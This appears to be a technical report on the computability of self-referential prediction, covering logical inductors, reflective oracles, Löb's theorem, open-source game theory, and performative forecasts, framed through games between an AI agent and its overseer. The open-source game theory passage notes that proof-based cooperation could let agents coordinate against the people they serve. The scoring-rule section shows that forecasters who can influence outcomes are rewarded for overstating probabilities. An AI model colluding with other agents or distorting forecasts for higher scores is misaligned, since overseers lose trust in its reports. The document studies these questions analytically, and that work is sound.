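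No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and a margin such as 0.01, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. To test whether an arbitrary sentence is provable, we could run two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day after the calculated one on which the price is more than that margin below 1. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. Together the searches would decide which sentences are provable, which no program can do.

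*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory also gives no upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation it needs. Garrabrant and colleagues agree that their algorithm is impractical. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out but resembles practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. They leave open whether a market with a small set of simple traders would work well in practice.

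Forecasters with narrower aims can have definite guarantees. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a method for a fixed list of continuous tests, assuming that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. The method records its past errors on these tests and chooses each forecast so that the next error cannot reinforce them. After T forecasts, the average error is at most M/√T, where M is the largest value the tests can take together. If M is 1, the average error after 10,000 forecasts is at most 0.01. An overseer concerned with a few known kinds of error could use this bound, but the bound would not cover patterns missing from the list or sentences that take years to settle.

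*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also measures exploitability, but at a single moment. It treats a language model's probabilities as prices and calculates the largest profit that a bettor with limited powers could guarantee when trading at most one share in total. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to an audit and 0.4 to no audit, the bettor can sell half a share of each for a total of $0.55 and pay out $0.50 whether or not the audit happens, for a profit of $0.05. The same method can compare a model's answers to differently worded versions of one question, which should have the same price. It doesn't require waiting for the model to learn, but it covers only sentences whose logical relations the bettor already knows.

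### Why traders must react gradually

A liar sentence is true exactly when its price is below p. A trader with exact access to the prices could therefore buy below p, sell at p or above, and profit every day, whatever price the market set. The restriction to continuous strategies excludes this strategy, so it may seem designed to hide the liar sequence's errors.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that a continuous trader sees prices with limited precision, and that something like continuity is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself. Vovk and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a sequence devised by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. Their forecasts approach 0.5, and no observer who measures them with finite precision can detect the bias. A trader's precision can also improve over time, because the trader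 may use increasingly narrow thresholds.

The restriction applies only to traders, whose strategies set the prices. The overseer in the audit game reacts abruptly when the price of carelessness crosses 1/2, which the theorems allow because the market only predicts the overseer's action.

Continuity protects the market only if traders' computing time is also limited. A trader with more time could run the market's own program, work out the exact price p of today's liar sentence and place an order to buy or sell a fixed number of shares. Such an order is continuous because it doesn't respond to prices. This trader would gain at least the smaller of p and 1 − p on every share and could exploit the market. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) similarly proves that when a market's returns follow a computable rule, some computable trader, which may depend on the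 market's program, makes a profit over every finite period. Logical inductors avoid this because their prices take longer to calculate than the time any efficient trader has.

A forecaster that also has to satisfy abrupt tests can randomise. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) uses Brouwer's theorem to show that deterministic forecasts, found as fixed points, can satisfy continuous tests. For classic calibration, which sorts forecasts with sharp cut-offs, it uses random forecasts and a different kind of argument. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) connects the deterministic and random approaches by smoothing a gambler's abrupt bets into continuous ones and then randomising the forecast slightly. The gambler's bet may depend on the forecast drawn, but the outcome must not, so the guarantee doesn't cover an overseer that reads the final forecast before acting.

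## What each approach can compute

The liar program queries whether it returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. In domain theory it never returns anything, whereas under every reflective oracle it returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2. This first real disagreement between the approaches comes from what a program can compute. A program can work towards a least fixed point by adding answers one at a time without ever withdrawing one, but some questions never get an answer. A reflective oracle answers every question, though no program can compute one. In logical induction, a program can compute each day's prices, but they may change on later days.

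### Three levels of computability

A number is computable if a program can calculate it to any given precision. A set is computable if a program can decide whether any given candidate belongs to it.

A set is computably enumerable if a program can list its members. The programs that halt form such a set, because we can run all programs in turns and list each one when it stops. A program not yet on the list may stop later or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell which. Similarly, a number can be approximated from below if a program can produce lower bounds that rise to it, even if they don't show how much is still missing. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the output probabilities of ordinary coin-tossing programs can be approximated this way. Their method searches the tree of possible coin tosses to increasing depths and adds up the probabilities of the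 branches on which the program has stopped with the output in question, so a branch with three tosses adds 1/8.

A number or set is limit-computable if a program can make guesses that converge to the right answer, with no bound on how long this takes. Halting is limit-computable, since we can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it stops. Other limit-computable problems may require switching the guess between yes and no many times. Leike and colleagues compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time and get a preliminary answer.

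If the complete probabilities are uncomputable, any method that approximates probabilities from below must leave some probability unassigned. To see why, suppose two probabilities add up to 1 and a program approximates both from below. Once the lower bounds reach 0.69 and 0.30, the first probability must be between 0.69 and 0.70, and running the program longer narrows the interval further, so both probabilities are computable.

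### The least partial oracle

Domain theory can compute part of a reflective oracle from below. The derivation is this report's own.

A partial oracle responds to each query (M, p) with 1, 0 or no answer (⊥). A machine that makes a query with no answer waits forever. One partial oracle is below another if the second gives every answer the first gives, and perhaps more. Under this order, partial oracles form a domain whose bottom element is the oracle that never answers.

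Let F be the step that runs every machine with a given partial oracle and returns a new one. The new oracle's answer to (M, p) is:

- 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p;
- 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p;
- ⊥ otherwise.

The first two conditions cannot both hold, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. Suppose a program N returns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, without using an oracle. The first application of F answers 1 to (N, 0.6) and 0 to (N, 0.8), and gives no answer to (N, 0.7). A second program that asks about (N, 0.6) waits forever at the bottom element, but it can finish once the first application provides that answer, so the second application can answer questions about it.

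Kleene's fixed-point theorem applies because F is monotone and continuous:

1. F is monotone. A finished run used only answers that were available, so adding answers elsewhere leaves it unchanged. Each machine's chances of returning 1 and 0 can only rise, and F never withdraws an answer.
2. F is continuous. Suppose M returns 1 with probability above p when it uses the limit of an increasing sequence of partial oracles. Finitely many finished runs already have a total probability above p, and each of them asks only finitely many questions. All the answers they need appear at some finite stage, so F gives its answer to (M, p) at that stage too.

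The sequence ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), … therefore leads to a least fixed point, the least partial oracle. Its answers are computably enumerable. A program can list them by running all the machines in turns, on longer and longer sequences of coin tosses, and supplying them with the answers it has listed so far. It adds an answer as soon as the finished runs have enough total probability to justify it.

### What the least partial oracle settles

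Every reflective oracle agrees with the least partial oracle wherever the partial oracle answers. The proof uses the stronger definition of a reflective oracle, which also covers programs that may not halt, and proceeds by induction on the stages. The bottom element gives no answers, so the claim holds there trivially. Suppose a reflective oracle O always gives the same answer as some stage wherever that stage answers. Every run that finishes at that stage then has the same probability with O, so M is at least as likely to return 1 with O as at that stage, and likewise for 0. If the next stage answers 1 to (M, p), then M returns 1 with probability above p at the current stage, and so also with O. By definition, O must then always answer 1. The argument for the answer 0 is the same. The limit contains only answers from finite stages, so O agrees with it too.

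The least partial oracle gives no answer about the liar program. At the bottom element the liar waits forever, so its probabilities of returning 1 and 0 are both zero. The next stage then cannot answer the liar's question, and this repeats at every stage. The oracle also gives no answer at thresholds other than 1/2. For example, every reflective oracle answers 1 when asked whether the liar returns 1 with probability above 0.49, but the least partial oracle gives no answer.

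In the grounded case, the overseer's program reads the log without using an oracle. The first stage answers the agent's question about an audit, and the second answers questions about the agent. In the self-fulfilling and self-defeating cases, answering each party's question requires an answer to the other's, so neither gets an answer.

The least partial oracle can answer some strategic questions if we write the programs carefully. In the self-defeating case, the agent's comparison program returns 1 with probability 1/8 if the overseer audits and 5/8 if it doesn't. The program can toss coins first, so that it returns 1 with probability 1/8, returns 0 with probability 3/8, and consults the oracle only in the remaining half of cases. The oracle then answers 1 for thresholds below 1/8 and 0 for thresholds above 5/8, but still gives no answer at 1/2, the threshold the agent uses.

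Suppose unaudited carelessness reduced the agent's payoff by 2 instead of 0. Care would then be better whatever the overseer did, and the two probabilities would be 1/8 and 3/8. The rewritten program would return 0 at least 5/8 of the time without consulting the oracle. The first stage would answer 0 to the agent's question, so the agent would be careful. If the overseer's program can also use that answer, the second stage's answer leads it to skip the audit. The least partial oracle can therefore settle a two-party game in which one party has an action that is always better.

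### Why no reflective oracle is computable

Leike and colleagues state that reflective oracles are not computable and say what kind of proof shows this. A short version of the proof starts with ordinary programs that use no oracle or coin flips. Some return 1, some return 0, and some run forever.

Suppose a program could calculate a reflective oracle's probability of answering 1 to any query. Given an ordinary program M, it could calculate this probability for the query (M, 1/2) to within 1/4. Let S(M) be 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If M returns 1, the oracle always answers 1, so S(M) = 1. If M returns 0, then S(M) = 0. If M runs forever, S(M) may be 0 or 1, but it is still defined. S therefore separates the programs that return 1 from those that return 0.

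No program can compute such an S. If one could, then by Kleene's recursion theorem there would be a program D that computes S(D) and returns the opposite. D always halts, so if it returns 1, then S(D) = 1, which means D returns 0. The same contradiction arises if it returns 0.

No program can approximate a reflective oracle's completed probabilities from below either. For each machine, the completed probabilities of 1 and 0 add up to 1, so approximating both from below would make them computable, which they are not.

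The separation argument also shows how powerful a complete table of the oracle's answer probabilities would be. Rounding the probabilities, as S does, gives the values needed to extend every computable partial function with outputs 0 and 1 to one that always has a value. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey of learning theory, describes the outside sources of information that can do this as those equivalent to a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Anyone with the table could therefore compute such an extension, which decides every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting itself.

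### Searching for a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable by searching through finite approximations of increasing detail. Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to programs with any finite number of possible outputs.

A candidate at level k assigns a probability to each of the first k queries in a fixed list of all queries, always a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The test runs each machine in those queries for at most k steps. When a machine calls the oracle, it receives each answer, 1 or 0, with slightly less probability than the candidate assigns to that answer, and otherwise stops without output. It also stops if it calls the oracle on a query beyond the first k. The machine's chances of returning 1 and 0 are therefore lower bounds on its chances with any full oracle close to the candidate. The candidate passes if it meets the two conditions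 for a reflective oracle with these lower bounds in place of the true chances. Wyeth and colleagues also require the answers to fit a single crossover point for each machine.

A program can carry out each test in finite time. It begins with a candidate at level 1, looks for a passing candidate at level 2 that changes the earlier probabilities only slightly, and repeats this at each later level. If a candidate has no passing extension, the program goes back and tries another. The permitted change halves at every level, so each answer converges along any infinite path.

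The search cannot run out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its probabilities gives a passing candidate at every level. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search returns to it only finitely many times and the choice there eventually becomes permanent. These permanent choices converge to a reflective oracle, but the program can never determine that it has returned to a level for the last time. The search would be slow even without dead ends, because there are 729 possible candidates at level 3 and about 39 million at level 5.

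If the safety margin is too small, the lower bounds can fall from one level to the next. This can happen with the margin Leike and colleagues use, which reduces each answer's probability by 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. Wyeth and colleagues reduce it by 1/2ᵏ, which guarantees that the bounds never fall.

The liar shows how the tests narrow the answer. Let x be the probability of answering 1 to the liar's question. With the larger margin, the liar returns 0 with probability at least x − 1/2ᵏ and 1 with probability at least 1 − x − 1/2ᵏ. If either bound is above 1/2, the candidate fails because it should have given a definite answer. Once the level is high enough to cover the liar's question and running time, only values of x within 1/2ᵏ of 1/2 pass. At level 10, x is between 0.499 and 0.501.

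A program that checks every candidate at a level can also confirm some answers that the least partial oracle misses. From level 8 on, if the level covers the liar, every passing candidate makes the liar return 1 with probability above 0.49. Every reflective oracle is close to one of these candidates, so every reflective oracle must answer 1 when asked whether the liar returns 1 with probability above 0.49. The least partial oracle cannot give this answer because it builds only on finished runs, while the program also uses a theorem that a consistent oracle exists.

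The passing candidates can be arranged as a computable infinite binary tree, with several binary choices in place of each larger one. Any infinite path through this tree gives a table for a reflective oracle. *On the Uniform Computational Content of Computability Theory* (2015) explains that a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic lets us compute an infinite path through any such tree. Computing some reflective oracle is therefore exactly as hard as computing some complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic.

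### Why a reflective oracle need not decide halting

An oracle that answers questions about programs' outputs need not reveal whether they halt, because it must also answer questions about programs that never halt, and either answer is allowed for those. Suppose an ordinary program returns 1 if it halts. The oracle answers 1 at the threshold 1/2 if the program halts, but it may also answer 1 if the program runs forever, so this answer does not show whether the program halts.

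Leike and colleagues prove that no single method can use every reflective oracle to decide halting:

1. Suppose a machine gives the correct answer with probability above 1/2, whichever reflective oracle it uses. A query to the oracle about this machine then gives the correct answer with certainty.
2. Apply the method with a limit-computable reflective oracle. A program that can decide halting can also find out when a sequence of guesses has settled. It asks whether a search for a later large change would ever halt.
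3. The program can then calculate, to within 1/3, how likely the oracle is to answer 1 when asked whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2. It returns the opposite of the likelier answer. Its behaviour is deterministic, so the oracle must predict it with certainty, which is a contradiction.

The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* adds that some complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic are weaker than a halting oracle. By the equivalence above, there is a reflective oracle whose entire table of probabilities is not enough to decide halting.

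Other reflective oracles contain far more information. Wyeth and colleagues show that if a program never returns anything, an oracle can complete its output in any way and still be reflective. Given an infinite list of programs that run forever, a reflective oracle could answer 1 about the n-th if the n-th ordinary program halts, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew this encoding could use the oracle to decide whether ordinary programs halt. The answers could also encode a sequence that is not limit-computable, so some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

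Leike and colleagues use the limit-computable oracles to deduce that every computable multiplayer game has a Nash equilibrium in limit-computable strategies. A program can therefore approximate the equilibrium, but it cannot compute how close its approximation is.

### Oracles for finitely many questions

An agent and its overseer may need the oracle to answer only a few queries. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find these answers by solving an ordinary game. They consider a list of n queries that is closed, meaning that the programs in it make only queries on the list, and bounded, meaning that each program makes at most B calls to the oracle. The corresponding game has n(2B + 1) players with two actions each, and at any Nash equilibrium, n of the players' strategies give the oracle's probabilities.

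The game has three kinds of player:

- A main player for each query (M, p) chooses the answer. Action 1 pays the probability that M returns 1, and action 0 pays p. The player therefore prefers 1 if the probability is above p, prefers 0 if it is below, and can randomise at a tie.
- B copy players for each main player supply the answers to separate calls. One player's action could not do this, because two calls with the same question must be independent.
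- An auxiliary player for each copy player forces the copy to use the main player's probability.

In the last part, let s be the main player's probability of action 1 and t the copy player's. The copy player earns 1 if it matches the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns 1 from action 0 if the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0, and earns 1 from action 1 if the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1. Its average payoffs are therefore t(1 − s) from action 0 and (1 − t)s from action 1. If t were above s, the auxiliary player would always play 0 and so would the copy, making t = 0, which contradicts t > s. If t were below s, both would always play 1, making t = 1, which contradicts t < s. Therefore t = s.

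The liar needs three players because it has one question and makes one call. Its main player chooses between payoffs of 1 − t and 1/2, so t and s are both 1/2. The audit game needs ten players because it has two questions and each comparison program makes two calls, one for each action it compares.

The method always works in principle, but computing equilibria is hard. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of search problems called PPAD. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class, including the search for approximate Brouwer fixed points. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that this holds even for two-player games. The difficulty carries over to finite oracles because the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues turn any game with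 rational payoffs and two actions per player into a list of oracle questions. A fast way to answer such lists would also solve those games quickly.

Exact answers may also be irrational, like 1 − 1/√2 for the program that queries the oracle twice about itself. A program can only calculate such a number to a chosen precision. The larger limitation is that the list must be finite and closed. An agent that considers all programs as hypotheses about its overseer has no such list, so it has to rely on the search for a full oracle.

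### The cost of a day's prices

A logical inductor solves a finite fixed-point problem each day, so its prices are computable. But Garrabrant and colleagues find them with an extremely slow search. With ten sentences and prices in steps of one cent, there are about 10²⁰ lists of prices to try, and each may need testing against up to 1,024 combinations of truth values. The search grows on later days, which require more sentences and finer prices.

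Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers. They expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days before the prices come close to their limits, and leave its size an open question.

A logical inductor's daily prices contain useful information about questions that no program can settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers a sequence of programs that run forever, perhaps without any proof that they do. For any computable time limits, however fast they grow, the price on day n of the sentence that the n-th program halts within its limit tends to 0. The least partial oracle never gives an answer about such programs, and a reflective oracle's answer may be arbitrary. By the same theorem, if the inductor's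 deductive process is consistent, the inductor learns to trust that the process will not produce a contradiction within any such limit.

Each sentence's limiting price is limit-computable, since the daily prices are a computable sequence of guesses. It is not computable in general, for the same reason that reflective oracles are not. For an ordinary program M, the price of the sentence "program M returns 1" tends to 1 if M returns 1, because the sentence is then provable, and to 0 if M returns 0, because it is then refutable. A program that could calculate every limiting price to within 1/4 would therefore separate the programs that return 1 from those that return 0, which is impossible.

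### Probabilities over arithmetic

A recent result shows that this limit does not depend on how logical inductors work. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines two requirements that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a logic of inductive reasoning. The logic's language must be rich enough for science, which the paper takes to include arithmetic, and its probabilities must be accessible, ideally computable.

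A framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The probabilities are therefore not even limit-computable.

Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some number up to n has it. The condition follows if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. They prove that any probabilities over arithmetic that satisfy both this condition and the basic laws of probability must be 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one.

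A weaker alternative requires probability 1 only for provable sentences and additivity only for sentences that provably exclude each other. Some assignments that meet these requirements are limit-computable. One construction goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. A program can do this in the limit by treating each sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others get 0, and averaging several such assignments gives probabilities in between.

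None of the weaker probabilities is computable. If a program could compute them, it could go through the sentences in order and choose each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of its choices positive. At least one of the two options always keeps it positive, and the program would eventually find one that does. The chosen sentences would form a computable, complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. The probabilities can't all be approximated from below either. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and a program could use these bounds to compute both.

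The limiting prices of a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic are probabilities of this weaker kind, so both halves of the result apply to them. Because they are limit-computable, they must break the Gaifman condition. Some programs run forever although the axioms cannot prove it. For any such program and each n, the axioms prove that the program has not halted by step n, so the price of that sentence tends to 1. But the price of "the program never halts" has a limit below 1, because a logical inductor's prices tend to 1 only for sentences the axioms prove.

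Mercier and colleagues doubt that limit-computable probabilities are useful. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they often know how fast the errors shrink, whereas nobody can bound the remaining error of a guess that is only limit-computable. This objection applies fully to the search for a reflective oracle, where the program may later abandon the branch that produced its current answer. It applies less to logical induction, because the criterion limits what efficient traders can gain from the daily prices themselves, but it still matters to anyone who needs accurate prices by a particular day.

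The approaches therefore give up different things:

| Approach | What it answers | Level | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least partial oracle | Questions that finitely many finished runs settle | Computably enumerable | Answers about the liar and similar circles, even where all reflective oracles agree |
| Reflective oracle | Every question about the outputs of programs that use it | Never computable; limit-computable for some oracles | Any sign that an approximate answer is close to final |
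| Reflective oracle for a finite list | The questions on a closed and bounded list | Computable to any precision, but as hard as finding equilibria | Questions about programs outside the list |
| Logical inductor, daily prices | Every sentence, provisionally | Computable | Consistency on a given day, and a known date by which prices are accurate |
| Logical inductor, limiting prices | Every sentence, consistently | Limit-computable, not computable | Certainty about unprovable truths, and any sign that a price has settled |

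## Which solution to choose when there are several

The approaches also disagree about self-fulfilling predictions, where several answers are consistent and even unlimited computing power would not reveal which is right. In the approval case, the overseer approves if it expects deference, and the agent defers if it expects approval. Either may randomise if it gives the other's action a chance of exactly 1/2. If a is the chance of approval and d is the chance of deference, the three solutions for (a, d) are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2).

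A single program can have the same three solutions. Suppose a program M queries a reflective oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and then returns the oracle's answer. M returns 1 with the same probability x that the oracle answers 1, and the oracle's conditions allow x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 1. The liar program differs from M only in reversing the oracle's answer, and it has one solution.

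The rules of the approval case are symmetric between yes and no. If we swap "approve" with "don't approve" and "defer" with "don't defer", the rules stay the same, but (1, 1) and (0, 0) trade places. A method that uses only the rules and treats the two labels alike must therefore select (1/2, 1/2) or nothing. To select (1, 1), a method needs something more, such as payoffs, a starting point or a convention.

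### What the approaches select

The least fixed point is (⊥, ⊥), which leaves both values undefined, just as Kripke's construction leaves the truth-teller without a truth value. It needs no tie-breaker because it doesn't choose among the other solutions.

Each of the three solutions comes from some reflective oracle, so the conditions that Fallenstein and colleagues set leave the choice open. The choice can even differ between machines that are nearly identical. Suppose M′ is a copy of M with an irrelevant comment added, except that M′ queries the oracle about itself instead of about M. Their existence theorem lets us fix the oracle's answer at 1 for M and 0 for M′, then find suitable answers to all other queries. Agents that share an oracle coordinate because they read the same answer, but the theory assumes the shared oracle and does not explain how they came to have it.

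For a logical inductor, the construction can affect which solution is chosen. Suppose that on some day the combined trader trades only one sentence, and at price x it buys 4(x − 1/2) shares, or sells if this number is negative. At a price of 1/2 it does nothing. At $1 it buys two shares that can never be worth more than $1 each, and at $0 it gives away two shares. It cannot profit at any of these prices, so all three pass the algorithm's test, and the day's price depends on the order in which the algorithm tries them. This example covers one day and one very simple trader, but the solution that prices approach in the long run could also depend on the construction.

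### Valuing play by the worst fixed point

Higher-order game theory selects no solution and values a game by the agent's average payoff at the worst fixed point.

To apply this rule to the approval case, we need payoffs that fit the thresholds. Suppose each party gets 3 if the overseer approves and the agent defers, and 1 if neither happens. If only one party says yes, that party gets 0 and the other gets 2. If the other party says yes with probability q, saying yes gives an expected payoff of 3q and saying no gives 1 + q, so the threshold is 1/2. Each party's expected payoffs in the three solutions are 3, 1 and 1.5, so the worst-fixed-point rule assigns the game a value of 1.

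This value is a guarantee, because the agent gets at least 1 on average whichever solution occurs. But relying on it can make the agent very cautious. If the agent could leave the game for a sure payoff of 1.2, it would do so, even though staying might have brought 3.

The rule can also give two players values from different equilibria. In a game of Chicken, suppose both drivers get 2 if they both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The game has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and a third in which each driver tosses a coin to decide and gets 1.5 on average. Each driver's worst equilibrium is the one in which only that driver swerves, so the rule gives both drivers a value of 1, although no equilibrium gives 1 to both. An agent can therefore use the rule to compare its options, but not to predict what will happen.

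### Löb's theorem

Proof search is another way to settle a self-fulfilling prediction. It relies on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic. Let □P be the arithmetical sentence stating that P has a proof in the system. By Löb's theorem, if the system proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), it also proves P.

The theorem is surprising because □P → P looks like a harmless statement of trust in the system. But if the system proved this for a false sentence such as 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that the system is consistent.

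The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. By the diagonal method, there is a sentence ψ that the system proves equivalent to □ψ → P.
2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → P has one too. The system can also check the proof of ψ, which gives a proof of □ψ, and combining the two gives a proof of P. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □P.
3. By assumption, the system proves □P → P. It therefore proves □ψ → P.
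4. But □ψ → P is equivalent to ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
5. Since ψ has a proof, the system proves □ψ, and step 3 then gives P.

An actual program can search only proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) therefore proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose a proof system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

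The function f has to leave room for the extra text that each step of Löb's argument adds. Writing the number k takes about log k characters, and verifying an encoded proof takes additional characters. Critch expects verification in practical theorem provers to lengthen a proof by at most a constant factor, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

### Why two proof-searching programs cooperate

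Critch applies the theorem to a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. FairBotₖ is a version of FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k characters, and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates.

At first sight, two copies have two consistent outcomes. They could both find a proof and cooperate, or there could be no proof and both could defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In fact, both copies cooperate if k is large enough:

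1. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. Each copy's search covers that proof, so each copy finds one and cooperates. Then p(k) is true.
3. Step 2 uses only the program's text, so the system can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k.
4. Since k grows faster than log k, the bounded theorem gives a proof of p(k) for every k above some threshold.
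5. This general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. For large k the result fits within the limit, so both searches succeed.

Unlike mutual simulation, this proof search always ends, because it checks only a finite list of texts. The proof it finds doesn't trace the other program's search step by step.

The result also holds for programs that differ. An earlier program by Moshe Tennenholtz cooperated only with an exact copy of itself, so adding a comment to one copy would make both defect. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if each provably cooperates whenever it can find a proof that the other cooperates, and if each program's search limit is large enough and includes an allowance for the length of the other's code. FairBot also never cooperates with a defector, provided its proof system proves only true statements.

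If the overseer approves when it finds a proof of deference, and the agent defers when it finds a proof of approval, the same reasoning selects (1, 1). These programs select the action that requires a proof, even if the outcome is bad, because Critch's argument works equally well with the two actions exchanged. A program called CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and two CupodBots with large search limits defect. Similarly, an overseer and agent that say yes unless they find a proof of no would end up at (0, 0).

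### What the 2026 work adds

Open-source game theory studies programs that read each other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) make the proof-based part of the field more rigorous. Critch had worked with any proof system that met certain conditions. They define one system exactly, measure its proofs in symbols, and check their results with the proof assistant Lean. One result is that FairBot cooperates with itself whenever its limit on proof length is large enough. *Math for AI safety* lists the related problem of calculating an explicit limit above which two FairBots cooperate as open.

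Duclaux and colleagues also show that when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same search limit, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit. In their system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each bot into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

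Some outcomes remain open because a program may need to prove that another program's search fails. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot the search fails, so the program cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, within its own limit, that the program will cooperate. Showing that it can would settle an open problem about how long a proof system's proof must be to show that the system has no contradiction of a given length. Löb's theorem helps when finding a proof makes a statement true, but here the program cooperates because it finds no proof.

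There can also be several solutions when players choose which program to use. Duclaux and colleagues examine eight programs and find equilibria with full cooperation, with none, and with mutual cooperation in 11 of 18 meetings on average. They then simulate populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every population of the eight programs reached full cooperation from its random starting mix. When the researchers added two more programs, 97.5% of populations did.

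Programs may also have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removes. In one experiment, programs cooperated only if they put a probability of at least 0.8 on opponents with which they would cooperate. Every equilibrium had mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. The same reasoning could let agents coordinate against the people they are supposed to serve.

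### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is performative if making it changes the chance of what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money partly because of the forecast. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the actual probability is

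f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and each is accurate once the newspaper has announced it.

We might expect a reward for accuracy to be neutral between them. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they believe, as long as the forecast has no effect on the outcome. One such rule is the quadratic score, which for two outcomes is 2r − p² − (1 − p)², where r is the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. For the bank it gives:

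| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule, under which only an honest report gets the highest expected score, can make 0.6 the best of the three fixed points. The expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so a weighted average of two different forecasts scores below the same weighted average of their scores. Since 0.6 is 3/8 of 0.1 plus 5/8 of 0.9, at least one of 0.1 and 0.9 must score higher than 0.6. For the same reason, a forecaster in the approval case would never prefer 1/2 to both 0 and 1.

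The designer of the scoring rule can influence the choice between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose we add a bonus of 0.1 whenever there is no run, whatever the forecast was. Ordinary forecasters would still report their beliefs, because their reports could not affect the bonus. But a forecaster who can affect the outcome now expects a score of 0.91 at the lower fixed point and 0.83 at the upper one. A bonus for runs would have the opposite effect. So two scoring rules that are equivalent for ordinary forecasting can favor different fixed points when the forecast affects the outcome.

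The last row of the table shows a further problem. Without the bonus, the best announcement is that a run is certain, although this is not a fixed point. Announcing certainty overstates the true chance by about five percentage points but makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem is typical. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and randomly in a suitable way, then with probability 1, no forecast strictly between the extremes is both a fixed point and optimal. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best forecast was on average 0.1 away from the actual probabilities.

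For two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes under such a rule must vary enormously between forecasts, perhaps from millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 to a few cents near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

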